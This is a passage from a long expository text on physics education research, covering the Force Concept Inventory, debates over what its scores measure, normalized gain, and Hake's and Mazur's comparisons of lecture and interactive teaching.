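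Students also disagreed about how impetus behaves. Most of those who said that a ball leaving a tube had impetus thought it started to wear out immediately, much as Philoponus's motive force does. Some thought it lasted until the ball met resistance, which is closer to Buridan's view. Students used many different words for it, including "momentum", "energy", "power" and "acceleration". One student said of a moving object, "It's still got some force inside."

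### Arguing with the students

In interviews, the same 22 students repeated their written answers almost without exception and could usually give reasons for them. They were not easily swayed, even though the interviewer kept introducing contrary information and asking them to compare different situations.

Demonstrations were no better than discussion at changing students' minds. One student thought that a ball released from a rotating arm would briefly continue along a circular arc before following its proper curve. After watching a real ball released this way, he accepted that its path looked like a parabola, but insisted that the ball had briefly kept swinging in a way that "we cannot see with the naked eye". Other students said that the demonstration obeyed a different law and that their own principle applied to a slightly different case. Seeing realistic motion may help people choose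 the right path, as some experiments have found, but it seems less useful once they have committed to a wrong answer.

Most of the stubborn students did eventually give adequate explanations, after long discussions. Halloun and Hestenes say this was mainly because the students noticed inconsistencies in their own arguments when asked to reflect on them. This is encouraging for debate, since a debater can point out such inconsistencies too. However, the interviewer could question each student at length and had no opponent.

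### How the Force Concept Inventory works

For *Force Concept Inventory* (1992), Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer reused about half of the 1985 questions and wrote new ones to cover the concept of force more systematically. The first version had 29 questions, and the 1995 revision by Halloun, Hake and Mosca has 30. *Interpreting the Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes and Halloun, 1995) reports that the revision did not significantly affect scores.

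Each question on the Force Concept Inventory has five options, and with one exception in the original test, only one counts as Newtonian. The score is the percentage of Newtonian answers. Harvard students, given unlimited time, took 23 minutes on average. Hestenes and colleagues report that most physics professors at first find the questions too trivial to be informative, and are then shocked by how badly their own students do.

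The test covers six "dimensions" of the Newtonian concept of force: kinematics (the description of motion, including the difference between velocity and acceleration), each of Newton's three laws, superposition (how several forces on one object combine), and the different kinds of force, such as gravity, friction and the push of a surface. A parallel table lists 28 misconceptions and the answer options that suggest each one. Five are versions of the impetus belief: that a blow supplies impetus, that an object can lose its original impetus and get it back, that impetus fades, that it takes time to build up, and that it can carry an object round in a circle.

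One item about fading impetus closely resembles Clement's coin problem. Students choose the statement that best describes the forces on a ball thrown straight up, after it has left the hand. Several statements include a force left over from the throw, but they differ in how it gives way to gravity. In one, gravity acts all along, and in another it takes over only once the force of the throw has run out. A student can therefore choose a familiar account without having to draw an arrow or put a vague idea into words. All the impetus options earn zero, but a teacher can learn something about a student's version of the belief by looking at which one the student picked.

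A right answer is less informative than a wrong one. Swackhamer interviewed 20 students about their choices and found that those who understood an idea rarely missed the question about it, but students quite often chose a Newtonian answer for a non-Newtonian reason. Hestenes and colleagues point out that one question on their own test has a right answer that could also appeal to someone who believes that impetus decays. They therefore treat a score below about 80 per cent as an upper limit on what a student understands.

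Hestenes and Halloun proposed two thresholds. Students who score 60 per cent, or 18 of the 30 questions, have barely begun to use Newton's ideas coherently. Those who score lower typically confuse velocity with acceleration and believe that things other than forces influence motion. Hestenes and Halloun were willing to call students who score at least 85 per cent, or 26 questions, "confirmed Newtonian thinkers". Hestenes and his colleagues had set this higher threshold at 80 per cent in 1992.

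Both thresholds are approximate. Someone who knows the answers to 15 of the 30 questions and guesses the rest will score 18 on average, which is the lower threshold. But students seldom guess blindly, because the wrong options attract them. Hestenes and Halloun based the thresholds on interviews, scores on problem-solving tests and experience with their own courses. In an honours section where every student had an exceptional academic record, all those who started with scores below 60 per cent had difficulty, while those who started above it did not.

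The first FCI results matched those of the older test. The average score in a lecture course at Arizona State rose from 52 to 63 per cent, compared with 51 to 64 on the 1985 test. Across both tests, Hestenes and colleagues found nearly identical post-test averages for seven professors' classes, with more than 1,000 students in total. After a semester of mechanics, the average student had only just passed the threshold for starting to think in Newtonian terms. The researchers suggest that students may have made this modest gain on their own, but they did not test an untaught group. Teachers have since used the FCI to compare many kinds of course, usually by normalized gain.

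Hestenes interviewed 16 students starting a graduate course in mechanics and found that two still held the impetus belief. Three did not understand Newton's third law, but he could lead each of them to see and correct their mistakes by questioning them. Ten of the 16 had moderate to severe difficulty with the English of the questions, often because they overlooked prepositions and other small words. Hestenes and his colleagues dropped two questions from the draft because people usually misread them.

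A more recent study tested adults recruited online rather than from physics classes. In 2025, Hartshorne, Gutierrez and Li, in *How many factors underly cognitive mechanics?*, combined questions from five mechanics tests, including the FCI and its 1985 predecessor. The 463 adults who passed the attention checks answered 121 questions and got 29 per cent right on average. Inattention doesn't explain the low score, since the same people got 81 per cent of some easier mechanics questions right. The researchers didn't ask about physics training, and some of these adults had probably taken a course, but they are still closer to the likely lay judges of a debate than engineering students are.

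### What a score measures

If the FCI measures a single concept of force, people who understand the concept should get most questions right, and people who don't should get most wrong. Huffman and Heller looked for this pattern in *What does the force concept inventory actually measure?* (1995). They used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to get right or wrong together. The questions did not fall into the six groups that the test's designers had proposed. They seemed only loosely related, and Huffman and Heller warned teachers not to assume that the test measured students' understanding of a "force concept".

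Hestenes and Halloun replied that the six dimensions were meant to describe Newton's theory, not what students think. A student without a coherent concept of force will use one idea for a thrown ball and another for a rocket, so the student's answers should be only loosely related. On this view, the score measures how far a student's thinking is from Newton's theory, whatever the student believes instead. Hestenes and Halloun guaranteed that if physics professors took the test, every question would correlate almost perfectly with every other.

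In their reply, Heller and Huffman again urged caution, this time using data from 103 university students who had scored above 85 per cent. The correlations between questions were still low. Heller and Huffman concluded that even high scores do not show that students have a coherent concept of force.

In *The search for conceptual coherence in FCI data*, Halloun and Hestenes argued that this result came from the choice of statistic. For two questions, let a be the number of students who get both wrong and d the number who get both right, while b and c are the numbers who miss only one or only the other. The correlation is

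r = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Suppose a class of 500 students answers two questions about Newton's first law. If 499 get both right and one gets both wrong, r is 1. If 498 get both right, one misses only the first question and another misses only the second, r is about −0.002. The correlation drops from perfect to almost none, even though the class understands the law almost equally well in both cases. If all 500 get both questions right, the formula for r gives zero divided by zero.

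This objection is correct, and it invalidates most of the evidence about high scorers. On four of the 29 questions, all 103 students were right, so Heller and Huffman could not calculate a correlation for any pair that included one of those questions. Choosing students by their high totals also lowers the other correlations, because nobody in such a group can miss more than four questions. But the argument also undermines the earlier guarantee about professors, because their near-perfect answers would give correlations that are close to zero or impossible to calculate.

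The two sides agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest. Halloun and Hestenes accepted that most students don't develop a coherent concept of force in an introductory course, and that some teaching raises scores mainly by adding "bits and pieces of knowledge". Their opponents accepted that the FCI was the best available test for evaluating such courses. The disagreement matters most for middling scores, which are typical after a lecture course. Two students who both score 60 per cent may have learned quite different things, and one may still hold the impetus belief.

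Researchers have continued to look for groups of related questions, with mixed results. *Confirmatory factor analysis applied to the force concept inventory* (2018) points out that nobody had checked the proposed groupings on new sets of answers. *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025) avoids factor analysis, partly for the reasons that Halloun and Hestenes gave.

Hartshorne and colleagues found evidence of four factors in their combined test, but could not say what they were. Questions about tossed objects and questions about balls leaving a circular path, the two classic tests of the impetus belief, did not group together. If a single impetus theory produced the errors on both, people who missed one kind should tend to miss the other. The result therefore favours the looser accounts of intuitive physics, but only modestly, because the analysis counted all wrong answers alike and people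 can miss either kind of question for reasons unrelated to impetus.

### Retests

Traxler, Henderson and colleagues (2017), in *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory*, summarise earlier work on the test's reliability. Lasry and colleagues gave students the FCI twice, a week apart. On a standard measure of how consistent students' answers are across questions, where anything over 0.7 is acceptable, the test scored 0.9 the first time and 0.865 for the two sittings combined. Another researcher compared about 500 students' post-test results with their results on an ungraded quiz the following semester and found excellent agreement.

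A student's total can stay the same even if many of the answers change. Someone who gets 18 questions right one week might miss four of those the next week but get four others right, and still score 60 per cent. The Unabashed Academic (2011), a blog about physics education, suggested retitling Lasry and colleagues' paper, "The puzzling reliability of the Force Concept Inventory", to say that the FCI's reliability supports "resources theory". That theory, which is close to diSessa's, holds that students assemble their answers from small pieces of knowledge as they go.

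Hestenes and his colleagues had themselves advised against giving much weight to individual questions. This is no problem for a teacher comparing two courses, since a class average combines thousands of answers, but a debate judge decides one question at a time. A lay judge's FCI score would roughly measure how Newtonian their thinking is, but it would be much less reliable evidence of what they believe about the particular coin or rocket under debate.

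### Different groups, different questions

On average, men score 13 percentage points higher than women on pretests of the FCI and a similar mechanics test, and 12 points higher on post-tests. Most researchers have looked for the cause in students' preparation or attitudes, but Traxler and colleagues asked whether the questions are partly responsible. They used more than 5,000 pretests and a similar number of post-tests from four American universities to compare men and women with the same overall score, who should do equally well on a fair question. On the scale they used, a difference is large if one group's odds of answering correctly are about 1.9 times the other's, as when 65 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other get the question right.

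They found six questions that were substantially unfair to women and two that were unfair to men. *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force Concept Inventory* (2019) describes them. Those unfair to women concern a bowling ball falling out of an aeroplane, a cannonball shot off a cliff, a large box pushed across a floor and, in three questions, a drifting rocket that fires its engine. Those unfair to men concern the speed of a kicked puck and a small car pushing a truck. Removing all the significantly unfair questions halved the gap between men and women in the largest sample.

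Several of the questions that were unfair to women closely resemble the classic impetus problems, so wrong answers to them may reflect more than a belief in impetus. Traxler and colleagues could not find a physical idea or a kind of prior experience common to the unfair questions. They mention an experiment in which McCullough rewrote the FCI with settings stereotypically more familiar to women and gave it to people who were not studying physics. Women's scores stayed the same and men's fell, which suggests that some of the men's advantage on the original came from the settings. The result also fits the coiled hose experiment, where people did better when the object was familiar.

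Comparisons between countries raise a similar problem. Naylor, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents*, compared 4,750 students in the United States with 1,016 at the University of Johannesburg. They used a statistical model to estimate which skills each student had mastered, such as working with vectors, and then compared American and South African students with the same skills. On 14 of the 30 questions the difference was large by their scale, roughly equivalent to 50 per cent of one group answering correctly and 26 per cent of the other. The differences were concentrated in questions about how forces change motion and about forces between objects in contact.

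Naylor and colleagues believe that students in the two countries really reason differently about these questions. They found much the same differences when they matched skills to questions differently in the model, which gives this view some support. But the skills are broad, so two students with the same profile could still have learned different physics. Differences in how well students read the test's English might also contribute, given the trouble that Hestenes's graduate students had with it. *Evaluating the Force Concept Inventory for different student groups* (Persson, 2015) found the test reliable in most cases for engineering students in Norway, but Persson advised researchers to check it again whenever they use it in a new setting. Testing lay judges would be a new setting, since most validation studies have used people who had signed up for a physics course.

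## Lecture courses and interactive courses compared

The Arizona State lecture course raised its students' average on the FCI from 52 to 63 per cent. To judge whether that is a good result, one has to compare it with other courses, whose students may have started from very different scores. Physics teachers usually do this with the normalized gain, written g, which is the raw gain divided by the largest gain the class could have made:

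g = (post − pre) / (100 − pre)

The scores are class averages in per cent. The Arizona State class gained 11 points out of a possible 48, so its g was 0.23. A class that goes from 44 to 57 per cent has the same g, because 13 / 56 is also 0.23. If that class had reached 71 per cent instead, its g would have been 27 / 56, or 0.48.

These two values are the averages for lecture courses and interactive courses in the best-known survey of the subject, *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (Hake, 1998). The starting score of 44 per cent is also realistic, since it was the average pretest score of university students in the survey, excluding Harvard's unusually high scores. On a 30-question test, the average student in the lecture class gets about four more answers right than before, and the average student in the interactive class gets about eight more.

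### Why divide by the possible gain

The average pretest scores in Hake's survey ran from 18 to 71 per cent. A class that starts at 71 can gain at most 29 points, while one that starts at 18 can gain up to 82. Comparing raw gains therefore puts well-prepared classes at a disadvantage, while comparing post-test scores favours them.

Across all the courses in Hake's data, the pretest score had a correlation of −0.49 with raw gain and +0.55 with the post-test score. Ranking courses by either measure would therefore partly reflect how much the students knew when they enrolled. The correlation between g and the pretest score was only +0.02, which Hake took as justification for comparing high schools with universities on a single scale.

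Hake calculated g from class averages. Many other researchers calculate it for each student and then average the results, which can give a different number. Suppose a class has two students. One goes from 20 to 40 per cent, a quarter of the possible gain, and the other goes from 80 to 95, three quarters of it. Their individual gains average 0.50. But the class average rises from 50 to 67.5 per cent, so Hake's method gives 17.5 / 50, or 0.35.

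The results differ because Hake's formula counts some students more heavily. If student i has a pretest score preᵢ and an individual gain gᵢ, a little algebra shows that the gain of the class is

g = Σ (100 − preᵢ) gᵢ / Σ (100 − preᵢ)

A student who starts at 20 per cent counts four times as much as one who starts at 80 per cent. The two methods agree when gains are unrelated to starting scores. When the better-prepared students gain more, as in this example, the average of individual gains is higher.

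Individual gains are also distorted for students who start near the top of the scale. A student who gets 29 of 30 questions right before the course and 24 afterwards has a gain of −5, which cancels out the gains of ten classmates who each gained 0.5. For a student with a perfect pretest, the gain is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Marx and Cummings proposed a variant called normalized change, which keeps every student's result between −1 and +1.

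Bao (2006), in *Theoretical comparisons of average normalized gain calculations*, points out that the two methods generally give different results. Hake found that they usually agreed to within 5 per cent for classes of 20 or more. McKagan, Sayre and Madsen (2016), in *Normalized gain*, say the difference can be as much as 10 per cent, and they have found that researchers who print Hake's formula have often averaged individual gains instead. But 10 per cent of 0.48 is only about 0.05, and the difference between lecture courses and interactive courses in Hake's survey is five times as large.

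### Hake's 62 courses

Hake began asking for test results in 1992, in talks to physics departments and on email lists for physics teachers. He collected results from 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students. Fourteen of the courses were at high schools, 16 at colleges and 32 at universities. The teachers had given either the FCI or the older Arizona State test.

He classified the courses by what their teachers reported. In a lecture course, the teacher made little or no use of interactive methods and relied on lectures, step-by-step laboratory exercises, and exams of standard problems. In an interactive course, the teacher made substantial use of methods in which students thought about concepts and got immediate feedback from classmates or instructors. All 48 interactive courses had students work through questions together. Of these courses, 35 had students measure motion with computers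 in the laboratory, and 20 used "Concept Tests", which are short conceptual questions for a class to answer and discuss.

| | Lecture courses | Interactive courses |
|---|---|---|
| Courses | 14 | 48 |
| Students | 2,084 | 4,458 |
| Mean g | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Standard deviation of g | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Courses with g below 0.3 | 14 | 7 |
| Courses with g between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0 | 41 |
| Courses with g of 0.7 or more | 0 | 0 |

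The standard deviation measures how widely the courses in a group spread around their mean. Most lecture courses were within about 0.04 of their mean of 0.23, while interactive courses varied much more. Seven interactive courses, with 717 students, were below 0.3, as were all the lecture courses. Interactive courses did much better on average, but about one in seven did no better than a lecture course might have.

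Hake looked into those seven courses and found plausible reasons for their results. Some instructors had too little training in the new methods. Some courses gave students no credit for taking the activities seriously, set exams with hardly any conceptual questions, or used interactive methods in only one part of the course. In an earlier conference paper he had left these courses out, which raised the interactive mean to 0.52. He was right to put them back, because a teacher deciding whether to change methods must consider that the new ones might be used badly. He did not study the successful courses in the same detail, but he suspected that many of them had milder versions of the same problems.

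The gains of the lecture courses were strikingly close together. Even equally effective courses will have somewhat different gains, because different students happen to enrol. Hake had enough data on nine lecture courses to estimate that such chance differences would produce a standard deviation of 0.04. The actual standard deviation was 0.03, so there is no sign that any of the nine worked better than the others. This agrees with Halloun and Hestenes's finding that four very different lecturers at Arizona State produced the same raw gain. For 24 interactive courses, chance should also have produced a standard deviation of about 0.04, but the actual figure was 0.12. How well a teacher carries out the method, or who the students are, evidently matters a lot more in an interactive course.

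### Volunteers, teachers and time

Nobody assigned students or teachers to these courses at random, and Hake had only the results that teachers chose to send him. He acknowledged that this favoured courses with high gains, and repeated the point in *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*. A teacher who has spent a year redesigning a course may not report that students gained little from it. Low results from lecture courses probably went unreported too, but teachers sometimes published them as a baseline for their own new courses.

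Unreported interactive courses would have to be numerous to account for the whole difference. If there were one for every interactive course in the survey, and each did no better than an average lecture course, the true mean for interactive courses would be about 0.36, still well above the 0.23 for lecture courses. Hake's defence was that he wanted to know whether interactive methods *can* take a course well beyond what lectures achieve, and a sample of good courses is enough to show that. A school can't use such a sample to predict the results of an ordinary teacher who takes up the methods.

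Interactive courses may also have had better teachers or been taught at colleges with keener students. At five institutions, Hake could compare lecture courses with interactive courses that spent about the same share of the semester on mechanics.

| Institution | Lecture g | Interactive g | Class time spent on mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona State | 0.24 | 0.47 | 80% |
| Cal Poly | 0.25 | 0.56 | 100% |
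| Harvard | 0.27 | 0.56 | 60% |
| Monroe Community College, without calculus | 0.22 | 0.55 | 80% |
| Monroe Community College, with calculus | 0.22 | 0.47 | 100% |
| Ohio State | 0.18 | 0.42 | 70% |

The difference is between 0.23 and 0.33 in every comparison, close to the 0.25 for the whole survey, so neither selective colleges nor extra weeks of mechanics can have produced it. But Hake matched courses on how they divided class time, not on how long students worked or how much help they had. Indiana University's interactive courses, for example, had a help room that was staffed five to eight hours a day. Some of the benefit that Hake credits to interaction could come from this kind of help.

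It is harder to rule out that the interactive courses did better because of their teachers. Two thirds of the 12 interactive courses with gains of 0.60 or more had at least one instructor who had published on physics education, compared with about half of the other 36. Such instructors know the misconceptions well and care about correcting them. Still, the award-winning lecturer at Arizona State did no better than the other three lecturers, so it seems unlikely that good teachers would have reached 0.48 by lecturing. It is more plausible that interactive methods need a skilled teacher to work well.

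Results can also differ widely between groups of students taught the same way. At Monroe Community College, Paul D'Alessandris taught a day class and a night class in 1995 with the same materials and methods. The day class had a g of 0.47 and the night class 0.64. He attributed the difference to the night students, who were on average seven to ten years older and mostly paying their own way. Both classes were small, so chance may have played a part, but a gap of 0.17 between two classes with the same teacher is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from a comparison of any two courses.

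Interactive teachers probably did not raise scores by coaching students on the actual test questions. The questions are elementary, so such coaching should have produced much higher scores, but the best interactive course reached only 0.69. All the teachers who filled in Hake's questionnaire also thought they had avoided it. Interactive courses did spend time on the sort of conceptual question that the FCI asks, and Hake concedes that in this broad sense they taught to the test. Students also did not simply try harder because the test counted towards their grades, since the 11 interactive courses known to have offered no credit for it averaged 0.49.

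Interactive teaching does not seem to have hurt students' ability to solve problems. Thirty of the courses also gave the Mechanics Baseline Test, which requires more calculation. Courses with higher FCI averages tended to have higher averages on that test too (a correlation of 0.91), and interactive courses generally did better on it than lecture courses with similar students. Coaching for the FCI alone would not easily explain these results.

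A less visible weakness of the survey is that only about half of its gains came from matched data, meaning scores from students who took both tests. Weak students are more likely to drop a course, and if the pretest average includes them but the post-test average does not, the gain looks larger than it was. Suppose 30 students in a class of 100 average 30 per cent on the pretest and then leave, while the other 70 go from 50 to 57 per cent. Those who stayed gained 7 of the 50 points still available to them, or 0.14. Without matching, the class seems to have gone from 44 to 57 per cent, a gain of 13 out of 56, or 0.23.

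McKagan and colleagues note that 5 to 10 per cent of students typically drop out at universities, too few to matter much, but that up to 50 per cent can drop out at some community colleges. Unmatched data could have inflated gains in both lecture and interactive courses. This inflation would explain the difference between them only if many more weak students had left the interactive courses, and Hake's survey contains no evidence of that.

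### Better-prepared students

Hake's scale depends on g being unrelated to how much students knew at the start. But Coletta and Phillips (2005), in *Interpreting FCI scores*, found a correlation of 0.63 between a class's average pretest score and its normalized gain in 38 classes at seven institutions. That would mean about 40 per cent of the variation in gains between classes went along with differences in their pretest scores. Within three universities, individual students with higher pretest scores also had somewhat higher gains, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.33, though a fourth showed no significant relationship.

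They connected this with scientific reasoning ability. A student who is good at working out what follows from a hypothesis may start with a higher score and learn more from the same teaching. A teacher with such students would get a high g without teaching any better than a colleague.

Hake's near-zero correlation doesn't refute this, because his survey combined different groups. His high-school students averaged 28 per cent on the pretest and had a g of 0.55 in interactive courses, while his university students averaged 48 per cent and had a g of 0.45. Pooling the two could hide a positive relationship within each group. In the high schools, honours classes had higher gains than regular ones.

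Hake gets better support from Von Korff, Archibeque and colleagues (2016), whose *Secondary analysis of teaching methods in introductory physics* covered about ten times as many institutions as Coletta and Phillips did. They found no correlation between a class's average pretest score and its gain after allowing for the type of teaching and the test used. Gain was also uncorrelated with the typical entrance-exam scores at each university, although universities with higher entrance scores tended to have higher pretest scores. But they analyzed only class averages, so well-prepared students within a class may still gain more, as Coletta and Phillips reported.

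Preparation could account for the whole of Hake's result only if lecture courses had drawn much weaker reasoners than interactive courses at all five institutions in the table, which would be an implausible coincidence. Preparation matters more when someone compares two interactive courses with gains of, say, 0.45 and 0.55, and concludes that one teacher has the better method.

### Normalized gain and effect size

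In most other fields of education, researchers do not use g. They use an effect size called Cohen's d, which is the raw gain divided by the standard deviation of the students' scores:

d = (post − pre) / s

A d of 1 means that the average student moved up by one standard deviation. This measure doesn't depend on the maximum score, and it can rank courses differently from g. Suppose that one class goes from 30 to 50 per cent and another from 70 to 82, and that the standard deviation is 15 points in both. The class that started at 70 has the higher normalized gain, 0.40 against 0.29, but the lower effect size, 0.80 against 1.33.

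Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, compared the two measures in 89 courses with 4,551 students at 17 American institutions. The courses covered physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics and used nine tests in all. Normalized gain (g) and d had a correlation of 0.75, so a good deal of the variation in one measure is not shared by the other. Pretest averages correlated with g (0.43) but not reliably with d, and Nissen and colleagues concluded that g is biased in favour of students who start with high scores.

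They then used g and d to compare men with women, since men usually start with higher scores on these tests. Men gained more than women in 33 of 43 courses by normalized gain, but in only 22 by effect size. For example, if the men in a class go from 55 to 68 per cent and the women from 42 to 56, the women have narrowed the gap by one point. But g is 0.29 for the men and 0.24 for the women, so a teacher who looked only at normalized gain would think the course had served women worse.

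This is a problem for anyone who uses g to study fairness, but it is less clear that g is biased in general. If well-prepared students do learn more from a course, an accurate measure of learning should correlate with pretest scores. Some of the correlation may also have come from using nine tests, since students might both start low and improve little on an especially hard one. And d has a weakness too, because it depends on how much scores vary within a class. A gain of 15 points gives a d of 1 if the standard deviation is 15, but 1.5 in a selected class where it is 10, even though the students have learned no more.

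Coletta, whose 2005 results had cast doubt on normalized gain, later defended it. Coletta and Steinert (2020) replied to its critics in *Why normalized gain should continue to be used*, and Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues (2024) added to the defence in *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used*. Burkholder and colleagues objected that the gains of classes approximately follow a Cauchy distribution. Extreme values are so common in such a distribution that it has no true mean or standard deviation, so an average like Hake's 0.48 would never settle on a fixed value however many courses one added. Coletta (2023) disputes this in *Evidence for a normal distribution of normalized gains*. The Cauchy distribution can only be a rough description in any case, because g can't be greater than 1.

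Other researchers are dissatisfied with both measures. Donnelly, Mailloux-Huberdeau and colleagues, in *Comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for Force Concept Inventory results*, note that studies conflict on how g, d and pretest scores are related. *Beyond normalized gain improved comparison physics educational outcomes* describes nine years of results from one university, where 4,409 students took both tests. Post-test scores varied between semesters with the students' preparation, and neither g nor d removed this variation. The paper proposes plotting post-test scores against pretest scores instead, so that a teacher can see how students who started at each level ended up. This requires individual scores, but many published studies give only class averages.

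The choice of measure has little effect on the comparison of lecture and interactive courses. If two classes start at the same score and have the same spread of scores, the one with the larger raw gain has both the higher g and the higher d. With a standard deviation of 20 points, a class that goes from 44 to 57 has a d of 0.65, and one that goes from 44 to 71 has a d of 1.35. The two measures can rank classes differently only when the classes start from different scores or differ in their spread.

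### Hundreds more classes

Von Korff and colleagues collected nearly all their data from papers published between 1995 and 2014, instead of asking teachers for it. They searched for every report of results on the FCI or a similar test, the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation, from introductory courses at colleges and universities in the United States and Canada. They found 72 usable papers, which covered about 600 classes and 45,000 students (rounded up to 50,000 in the paper's subtitle). About 450 of the classes, with 31,000 students, had taken the FCI.

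*Incorporating microlearning videos, online exercises and assessments into introductory physics* (Netzer and Mittelstädt, 2021) gives a mean normalized gain on the FCI of 0.22 for lecture courses and 0.39 for interactive courses. A class that starts at 44 per cent would reach about 56 per cent with the average lecture course and about 66 per cent with the average interactive course. The difference was larger on the other test.

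The result for lecture courses is almost the same as Hake's, but the result for interactive courses, 0.39, is noticeably lower than his 0.48. Perhaps the teachers who volunteered their courses to Hake were unusually good at this kind of teaching, as one would expect from the way he recruited them. Or the methods may have become less effective as they spread beyond their inventors. Either way, 0.39 is probably the better guide to what an interactive course achieves, and even that may be too high, since researchers can decide not to publish disappointing results. At least some did publish them, because the collection includes a class with a negative gain.

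Within each type of teaching, the gains again varied widely. Von Korff and colleagues found no effect of class size or type of institution, although they had little data from community colleges and small liberal arts colleges. They suspect the variation comes from how well teachers used interactive methods and how much time they spent on them, but few papers reported either in enough detail to check.

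The label "traditional" can also mislead. In *Comparing large lecture mechanics curricula using the Force Concept Inventory* (2011), a study of five thousand students at Georgia Tech, it refers to the curriculum, as opposed to a newer one called Matter & Interactions, and not to how anyone taught it. The traditional group's average rose from 48.9 to 71.3 per cent, a g of about 0.44. That is nearly twice the usual figure for lectures, but it is no evidence that lectures alone can produce such a gain.

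More recent figures for lecture teaching are similar. In the winter of 2020–21, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Technical University of Berlin taught its large physics course for engineers online, with live virtual lectures, short videos and exercises marked by computer. Netzer and Mittelstädt report that the 50 students who took the FCI twice went from an average of 11.2 right answers out of 30 to 15.7, and they give the normalized gain as 0.23. They classed the course with lectures because students mostly worked through the material alone. More than 800 students take the course each year, so the 50 may not be typical. Still, they did no better than students in an ordinary lecture course despite getting quick feedback from a computer, which suggests that discussion with other people contributes to the gains from interactive teaching.

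### What a gain of 0.23 leaves in place

In the class that goes from 44 to 57 per cent, the average student gets about 17 of the 30 questions wrong before the course and 13 wrong after it, which is less than a quarter of the possible improvement. Still, students would be unlikely to gain that much just by getting older. Hake cites Saperstein's estimate that scores rise by three or four percentage points a year in the late teens without any teaching. That would account for between one and two of the 13 points gained in a semester.

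A class would average a gain of 0.23 if about a quarter of the students learned nearly everything and the rest learned nothing, so the figure does not mean that each student has lost 23 per cent of their misconceptions. It is also a net figure, because students quite often miss questions on the post-test that they got right on the pretest, according to research by Lasry and others that McKagan and colleagues cite. Some of those first answers may have been lucky guesses.

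Progress also varies by question. *Exploring Pedagogical Content Knowledge of Physics Instructors and Teaching Assistants* (2013) gives results for each question from traditional courses without calculus, with 601 students before teaching and 899 after. On a question about a collision between a truck and a small car, the share who thought the truck pushed harder on the car than the car did on the truck fell from 73 to 39 per cent. The share who correctly said that the forces were equal rose from 26 to 60 per cent, a normalized gain of 0.46. On a question about where two balls of different weights land after rolling off a table at the same speed, correct answers rose only from 27 to 44 per cent, a gain of 0.23.

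The best comparison for the impetus belief is still the one from Arizona State, where the share of students who showed it at least once fell by about a third in a lecture course. Lectures therefore seem to correct this belief about as slowly as they correct the other errors on these tests. A class that starts at 44 per cent and takes an average lecture course ends just short of the 60 per cent at which Hestenes and Halloun thought students begin to use Newton's ideas coherently. An interactive class with the same starting score ends at 66 to 71 per cent, which is above that threshold but well below the 85 per cent they required of a confirmed Newtonian. Having passed introductory physics is therefore a weak qualification for judging a debate about mechanics, and weaker still if the judge took the course years ago and learned from lectures.

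## Does more practice remove the errors?

Students in a lecture course spend much of their time on standard problems. Experience at Harvard and a study from South Korea suggest that solving more of them often doesn't correct students' intuitions. But Chinese students who have had five years of physics at school do very well on the FCI before they attend any university lectures on mechanics.

### Three light bulbs at Harvard

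Eric Mazur had taught introductory physics at Harvard for six years when he came across Halloun and Hestenes's papers. His students did well on problems he considered difficult and rated his teaching highly, so he assumed they would not have the trouble the papers described. When he gave them the test, one student asked whether to answer "according to what you taught us" or the way they normally thought about such things. The class scored little better on it than on its last midterm exam, which Mazur had thought far harder.

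In the spring of 1991 he put a pair of questions about electric circuits on another midterm. One needed no calculation and described a battery lighting three identical bulbs, A, B and C, in a single loop. Closing a switch creates a path around bulb C. Students had to say how this affects the brightness of the bulbs, the current from the battery, the voltage across each bulb and the total power.

Suppose the battery supplies 12 volts and each bulb has a resistance of 2 ohms. (Real bulbs change their resistance as they heat up, but that doesn't affect the direction of the changes.) With the switch open, the current is 12 / 6 = 2 amperes. When the switch closes, the current bypasses bulb C, which goes out. With only two bulbs resisting it, the current rises to 12 / 4 = 3 amperes. The voltage across A and B rises from 4 to 6 volts each, they get brighter, and the total power rises from 24 to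 36 watts.

The other question was a standard textbook problem. Students had to calculate the current through one resistor and the voltage between two points, using the rules for how currents divide at junctions and how voltages add up around a loop. Most physics teachers would consider this harder than the bulb question, but students averaged 6.9 out of 10 on it and 4.9 on the bulb question. Two thirds of them scored at least 7 on the textbook problem, compared with one third on the bulb question.

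Mazur thought many students believed the battery kept supplying the same current, which now split between bulb C and the new path. A student who believed this would say that bulb C gets dimmer, which earned the marks for that part, but would get most of the other parts wrong. A student could therefore lose up to eight of the ten marks through one mistaken idea, which probably exaggerates the difference between the averages. Still, many students got full marks on the textbook problem and two or fewer on the bulbs, and Mazur saw the same pattern in other pairs of questions for the rest of the semester. These students could evidently apply the rules but could not picture what the current does.

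### Arguing with the person in the next seat

Mazur then switched to a teaching method he called peer instruction, which Crouch and Mazur (2001) describe in *Peer Instruction*. Students read about the topic before class, and the lecturer gives a short presentation on one central point and asks a multiple-choice question about it. The students think alone for a minute or two and report their answers. For the next two to four minutes they try to convince their neighbours, then they answer again and the lecturer explains the solution. These questions take up a third to a half of class time. Students get no marks for answering them correctly in class, but similar questions appear in the exams.

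The table shows average FCI scores in per cent for some of the years that Crouch and Mazur report.

| Course | Year | Teaching | Before | After | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With calculus | 1990 | Lectures | (70) | 78 | 0.25 |
| With calculus | 1991 | Peer instruction | 71 | 85 | 0.49 |
| With calculus | 1994 | Peer instruction | 70 | 88 | 0.59 |
| With calculus | 1997 | Peer instruction | 67 | 92 | 0.74 |
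| With algebra | 1998 | Peer instruction | 50 | 83 | 0.65 |
| With algebra | 1999 | Lectures | (48) | 69 | 0.40 |
| With algebra | 2000 | Peer instruction | 47 | 80 | 0.63 |

Nobody gave a pretest in 1990 or 1999, so the figures in brackets are averages from nearby years. The estimate matters most for 1990, because a class that starts so high has little left to gain. If the students had started at 66 per cent, their g would have been 12 / 34, or 0.35, and if they had started at 74, 4 / 26, or 0.15. But measured pretest averages stayed at 70 or 71 per cent from 1991 to 1994, so the 1990 estimate is unlikely to be far off. Even a g of 0.35 would be well below the 1991 figure.

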